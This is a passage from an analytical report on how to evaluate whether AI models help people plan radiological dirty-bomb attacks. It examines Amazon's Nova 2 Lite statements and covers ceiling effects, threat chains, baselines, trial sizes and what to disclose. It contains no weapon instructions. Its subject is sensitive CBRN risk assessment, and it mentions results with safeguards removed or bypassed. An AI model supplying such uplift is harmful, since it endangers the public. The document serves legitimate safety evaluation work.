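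The statements about Nova 2 Lite are harder to reconcile. On 2 December 2025, AWS wrote that it saw "no indications" that the model increased access to information about any of the four kinds of threat. In that month's Nova 2 technical report, Amazon said that the models were below the critical threshold and that assessments were continuing, but gave no separate radiological result. The January 2026 report described meaningful radiological uplift.

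The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The fact sheet may describe the model with its new safeguards in place, or Amazon may have written it before the study was finished. AWS also chose a much more demanding baseline, comparing the model with internet searches, science articles and paid experts. A model that helps someone who has only a search engine may add nothing for someone who can hire a radiation physicist. But the person in Amazon's scenario had $7,500 and no organization, and the framework's threshold is about non-experts, so the search engine is the more relevant comparison. By that comparison, there was an indication that the model added something.

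The January report still concludes that Nova 2 Lite "remains below the overall CBRN threshold". If it describes the trial that Gupta and colleagues published, that conclusion is puzzling, because the radiological plans exceeded all four tests that were supposed to define the threshold. Amazon's framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one type should be enough. Amazon may have meant the model after mitigation, or it may have weighed one slight excess against three results below the threshold. The second would be a mistake, because good results on smuggling and biology don't make a model less helpful to someone planning a radiological attack. A customer who read only the overall verdict would also not know that Amazon had found anything to fix.

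## Why uplift may be small, and what an assessment must measure

Amazon's trial found that a model improved written radiological plans, but there are two good reasons to think that this adds little danger. The information may be so easy to find that people with a search engine already do nearly as well, or radioactive material may be so hard to get that a better plan seldom leads to an attack. These reasons concern different steps of the threat chain, and either can be true without the other.

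### When public information is enough

If people with ordinary tools succeed at a task with probability b, a model can raise that to 1 at most. The largest possible relative gain is

(1 − b) / b

When b is 0.9, the limit is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. On a task that easy, a trial would find little uplift even from a perfect model.

The test itself can also create a ceiling. If evaluators ask only for facts that anyone can look up, both groups will score well, and the result will mainly show that the questions were easy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a pilot study to check for this and for a floor, where the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without help.

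The 11% limit applies to a single step, but small gains compound along a threat chain. If unaided people have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, they complete all four about 66% of the time. A perfect model could raise that to 100%, a relative increase of 52%.

Amazon's result suggests that the radiological baseline was below the ceiling. A gain counted as material only if it covered at least a tenth of the scale, which is impossible if the search-engine group already averages more than nine-tenths of the maximum. This rules out a ceiling only for the metric that met this threshold, and the baseline may well have been close to the ceiling on other steps.

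### When material is the obstacle

The argument from material doesn't depend on what information is public. Under this argument, a model might greatly improve an attacker's plan, but the obstacle would still be obtaining the material. The table uses invented numbers and reduces an attack to three steps.

| Situation | Planning | Material | Execution | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material hard to get, no model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
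| Material hard to get, with model | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.6% |
| Material easier to get, no model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.0% |
| Material easier to get, with model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.6% |

When material is hard to get, the model's help raises the chance of a successful radiological attack by 0.6 percentage points. When material is easier to get, the same help raises it by 3.6 points. The relative increase is 60% in both cases, so the first result could accurately be reported as either a 60% increase or a 0.6-point increase. The relative figure is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the absolute figure.

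The argument assumes that the model doesn't help with the bottleneck. If it also raised the chance of getting material from 0.05 to 0.08, the overall chance would be 2.56% instead of 1.6%. Those three percentage points at the hardest step have the same effect as the thirty in planning, because each improvement multiplies the total by 1.6. An evaluator who leaves out acquisition because it is a matter for physical security therefore misses the step where a small increase in the chance of success matters most.

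It also assumes that average figures for each step can be multiplied, which fails if the people a model helps are not the people who can get material. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten works with radioactive sources and has a 50% chance of obtaining material, while the other nine have no chance. The average is still 0.05, and with a planning score of 0.5 for everyone, the overall chance is still 1%. If a model helped only the nine outsiders, the average planning score could rise to 0.8, but the overall chance would stay at 1%. If the model instead made the insider's planning perfect and did nothing for the others, the average score would rise only to 0.55, but the overall chance would double to 2%.

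*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) mentions a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Simple ways of combining the probabilities in them often wrongly assume that the parts of the argument are independent. For RDDs, this is a strong reason to report results for each kind of attacker and not only an average.

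### Finding information, saving time and attracting newcomers

Public information may be of little use to a beginner, who has to know that it exists, tell it from the errors around it and see how the pieces fit together. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, found that widely used chatbots could assemble existing information into viable attack plans, none of them radiological, within hours instead of weeks or months. An uplift trial would have to time a comparison group to measure the time saved properly.

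Most trials give everyone the same few hours, so they can't show whether a model makes people more capable or only faster. Gupta and colleagues reminded their graders that the participants had worked under time pressure, while a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare. Suppose people with a model write a plan worth 60 points in six hours, and people with a search engine need 20 hours to do as well. A six-hour trial would find uplift, but a 40-hour trial might find none.

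Speed probably matters less for an RDD than for a cyberattack on a system whose owner is about to repair it. Barot and Cummings had enough time for their reading. But a project that takes months gives a plotter more chances to lose interest and other people more chances to notice. A trial could record when each participant first reaches a set standard, and let some of them keep working for several weeks.

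A model might also increase the number of people who try. Murray and colleagues break risk into four factors, which can be written as

expected harm per year = N × f × P × H

where N is the number of attackers, f the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. An uplift trial measures only P and perhaps H. Its organizers choose the participants, assign them the role of attacker and ask them to write a plan, so it can't show whether the model would tempt anyone who would otherwise have done nothing.

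*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies this method to cyberattacks, calls the change in P "efficacy uplift" and the change in the number of attacks "volume uplift". The two multiply. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so that one attack succeeds every ten years on average. If a model raises the chance to 1.6% and the number of attempts to 20 a year, one succeeds about every three years. The expected number of successes has more than tripled, but a trial would have found only the 60% gain in the chance of success.

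Volume uplift is more plausible for cyberattacks, where one person can automate thousands of attempts, whereas every RDD attempt needs its own material and somebody willing to handle it. Any additional people who tried would also probably be less able than those who would have tried anyway, which would lower the average chance of success, and an honest answer about the difficulties might deter some of them. But nobody has measured the effect, and the historical record is too limited to rule it out. There has been no successful dirty bomb attack anywhere in the roughly four years since ChatGPT appeared. Even if such attacks occurred at random at a steady rate of 0.75 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years, so the record rules out little beyond a dramatic surge.

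Murray and colleagues would fill such gaps with structured expert estimates, giving each factor a range instead of a single number and simulating many combinations. They have tested the method mostly on cyber risk, where there are many incidents to learn from. For an RDD, a precise forecast of yearly damage would mostly reflect the experts' guesses. The method is more useful for finding which guess matters most. If the chance of getting material could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3, the estimate of absolute uplift varies thirtyfold for that reason alone, and repeating a planning trial with twice as many people would hardly narrow it.

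Planning trials can still be useful. A developer can't inspect every hospital storeroom, but it can measure what its own model adds and publish the result in a form that others can combine with what they know about access to radioactive material.

### What to specify

A useful assessment would need at least the following:

| Item | What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Separate radiological and nuclear results | One risk hiding behind the other |
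| Attacker | Training, money, accomplices and experience with AI | Applying one group's result to everybody |
| Baseline | Search without AI, and an older public model | Ignoring help that is already available |
| Threat chain | A score for each step and for the whole chain | A good plan concealing an impossible step |
| Time | Hours taken to reach a set standard | Confusing speed with ability |
| Harm | Casualties and cost, reported separately | Overlooking contamination |
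| Safeguards | Results with and without them | Confusing refusal with ignorance |

The baseline is the hardest of these to get right. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviewees' comparison groups ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete, so a coding assistant doesn't replace working without any tools.

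Comparing a new model only with search can overstate what the model adds, because the result includes help that people could already have had from last year's chatbot. If the evaluator instead compares it only with last year's chatbot, a series of small increases can add up unnoticed, which an interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if every generation adds four points and the warning threshold is ten, five generations can add 20 points without setting off a warning. Using both comparisons avoids this, provided that the evaluator keeps the search-only group as a fixed reference.

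Keeping the search-only group away from AI is difficult because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. If a fifth of that group secretly used an equally good model, a true gain of ten points would look like eight. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed lending participants restricted laptops or blocking sites on the network. They also suggested letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that researchers could exclude their data.

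An assessment should describe the attacker's experience with AI, because it can change the result as much as knowledge of radiation does. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that studies confuse how well people use a model today with how well they would use it a few years after its release. Later skill matters more for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it. An evaluator could estimate that skill by training one group to use the model before the trial.

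Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to vary conditions that could make a model more helpful, such as extra computing time, access to tools, specialist fine-tuning and repeated sessions. Testing every combination would be too expensive. A sensible compromise is to give one group the most helpful setup that a poorly funded attacker could plausibly assemble.

No trial can cover every kind of attack. As an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. This is a particular problem for RDDs because insiders and outsiders face such different obstacles. A result for one group should never be labelled simply "radiological".

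Amazon's experts scored both single steps and the whole plan. Evaluators could publish both kinds of score for the threat chain, so that readers can check whether they are consistent. If experts give each of four steps a 70% chance, which implies about 24% overall, but give the whole plan 40%, their scores are inconsistent and readers should not put much trust in either figure.

Testing without safeguards shows what the model can contribute if somebody bypasses or removes them, while testing with them shows what an ordinary customer gets. Suppose the gain is 15 points without safeguards and two points with them. A developer that publishes only the second figure is reporting a result that depends on its filter, and the next successful workaround could restore the other 13 points. The model and its filters must also stay the same throughout the trial. One team in the interviews noticed that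 a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests, and a change like that during a long study would mix the two conditions.

Evaluators could estimate cost as well as casualties by giving the participants a goal that includes contamination. The panel would then need an economist or somebody who has managed a cleanup, because radiation specialists may be poor judges of what it costs to close a business district.

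*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result, covering who took part, what access they had, which outcome it changed and by how much, what the comparison was, and over what period. A radiological result, again with invented numbers, might read: "Among people with one college course on radiation, six hours of access to the model without safeguards raised experts' ratings of their written radiological plans by 8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 1 to 15), compared with access to a search engine." Unlike "safe to release", this lets a reader see what the evaluators did and how far the finding applies.

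### How many people a trial needs

Small trials miss real effects. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gain worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a gain of that size. For a ten-point gain, a standard deviation of 25, the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, this gives

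n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 98

So a trial with one comparison needs about 196 people. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number. Stricter standards raise it too:

| Standard for detecting a ten-point gain | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5% significance, 80% power | 98 |
| 5% significance, 95% power | 162 |
| 0.5% significance, 80% power | 166 |
| 5% significance shared among 20 comparisons, 80% power | 187 |
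| 0.5% significance, 95% power | 248 |

Existing studies are mostly smaller. The ones Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would have about a 55% chance of detecting the ten-point gain.

Amazon's radiological trial compared 35 people who used the model from the start with 85 who worked without it. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, the trial had roughly an even chance of detecting a true gain of ten points, before any correction for testing many metrics. Under the same assumption, a correction for 20 comparisons would have raised the threshold for significance to about 15 points, so a true gain of ten could have reached it only if the trial overestimated the gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is a reason to expect a smaller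 effect if the trial is repeated, even if the original finding is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether uplift studies should guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a 0.5% significance level for new claims, because false alarms in a young field create bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a real danger is worse. They recommend 95% power at the ordinary 5% significance level and warn that the Bonferroni correction, which Amazon used, can hide real risks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of trying to reach a yes-or-no answer.

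The best standard of evidence depends on how the answer will be used. A developer deciding whether to strengthen its filters can act on weak evidence, since an unnecessary filter does little harm. For that purpose, Vaccaro and colleagues are right. A researcher who announces that AI makes radiological attacks easier should meet the stricter standard. Detailed description helps explain why a model helped, but whatever kind of study comes first, the developer must still either release the model or not.

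A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't by itself show that a model is safe, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which the evaluator first sets the largest acceptable gain and then checks whether the data exclude anything bigger. This requires a much larger trial if the model helps a little than if it doesn't help at all. If the model adds nothing, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 77 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a ten-point gain. If the model adds five points, the same test needs about 309 per group.

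A trial that met the full specification would be very large. With 98 people in each of four groups (search alone, an older model, the new model with safeguards and the new model without them), it would need 392 people. Adding a second type of attacker would double that to 784, and repeating everything for nuclear weapons would double it again to 1,568, about three times the size of Amazon's entire trial. At Amazon's rate of recruitment, the organizers would need to invite over 20,000 people.

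Showing that a model helps more with radiological weapons than with nuclear ones is also harder than measuring either gain, because the difference includes the uncertainty in both. Detecting a ten-point difference between the gains takes about 784 people in four groups, four times as many as a single comparison. That assumes the radiological and nuclear tasks are similar enough to compare, which they were not in Amazon's trial.

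Evaluators can use fewer participants if they reduce the noise in the scores. If each participant first completes a practice task whose score has a correlation of 0.6 with the final one, adjusting for it cuts the number needed per group from 98 to about 63. Using more graders also helps. Suppose a standard deviation of 25 combines real differences between plans, with a standard deviation of 20, and random differences between graders, with a standard deviation of 15. Averaging four graders' scores instead of using one grader would then cut the number from 98 to about 72.

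If money is short, the comparison to fund is between poorly trained ideologues using a search engine and similar people using the new model without safeguards. It requires 196 people, and the other questions depend on its result. If the gain is clearly negligible, testing the safeguards adds little for that attacker. Otherwise, the developer knows where to spend the rest of the budget.

Repeating even this trial for every new model would be too slow. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting later models' uplift from benchmark scores, which are easy to collect, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. Fitting the prediction formula requires results from many human trials with different models. Biology may soon have enough, but for radiological weapons there is only one detailed trial, of one unnamed model, which is too little data to estimate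 a trend.

### What evaluators can publish

Concern about helping attackers explains only some of the secrecy in this field, because evaluation reports also omit details that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and four of them don't give the number of participants. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that model reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise.

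*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, shows that evaluators can agree on what a developer should disclose about a sensitive subject. It gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies and doesn't cover radiological weapons. Many of its basic requirements would probably carry over, but it would need additions for the ways an RDD differs, such as the cost of contamination.

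Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For a radiological trial, the tiers might look like this:

| Readers | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Group sizes, type of attacker, baseline, time allowed, model version, date, overall results with confidence intervals, and whether safeguards were on |
| Regulators and approved researchers | Results for each step, scoring instructions and anonymized ratings |
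| A few people with a specific need | Scenarios, participants' plans, conversations with the model and graders' comments |

Publishing results for individual steps could show an attacker which model to consult about which problem, but outsiders need those results to tell whether the model helped at the bottleneck. Publishing two combined scores instead, one for everything up to obtaining the material and one for everything after it, would give policymakers most of what they need and an attacker very little.

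People can use even an overall score to identify the most helpful model. To prevent this, a developer can fix the problem before publishing, as Amazon did, and preferably report the size and results of the retest. That doesn't work for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the version they downloaded. Developers of open-weight models should therefore test before release and, if the gain is large, warn the government before telling the public.

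*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers share their data, materials and prompts, which would be reckless for a trial that had produced dozens of plans for radiological attacks. But it also describes a level of openness called verification, at which an independent party confirms that the researchers did what they reported. For RDDs, verification could replace public sharing. The NNSA has the expertise and clearances to verify such a trial, and a national AI safety institute could do so with help from radiation specialists.

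Checking should begin before the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national institutes run a secure register where evaluators deposit their plans and thresholds before collecting any data. Reviewers could later confirm that nobody had changed a threshold after seeing the results, without making the scenarios public. An entry could contain only a date, the type of attacker, the baseline and the gain that would count as worrying, and the developer could publish it on the day the trial starts.
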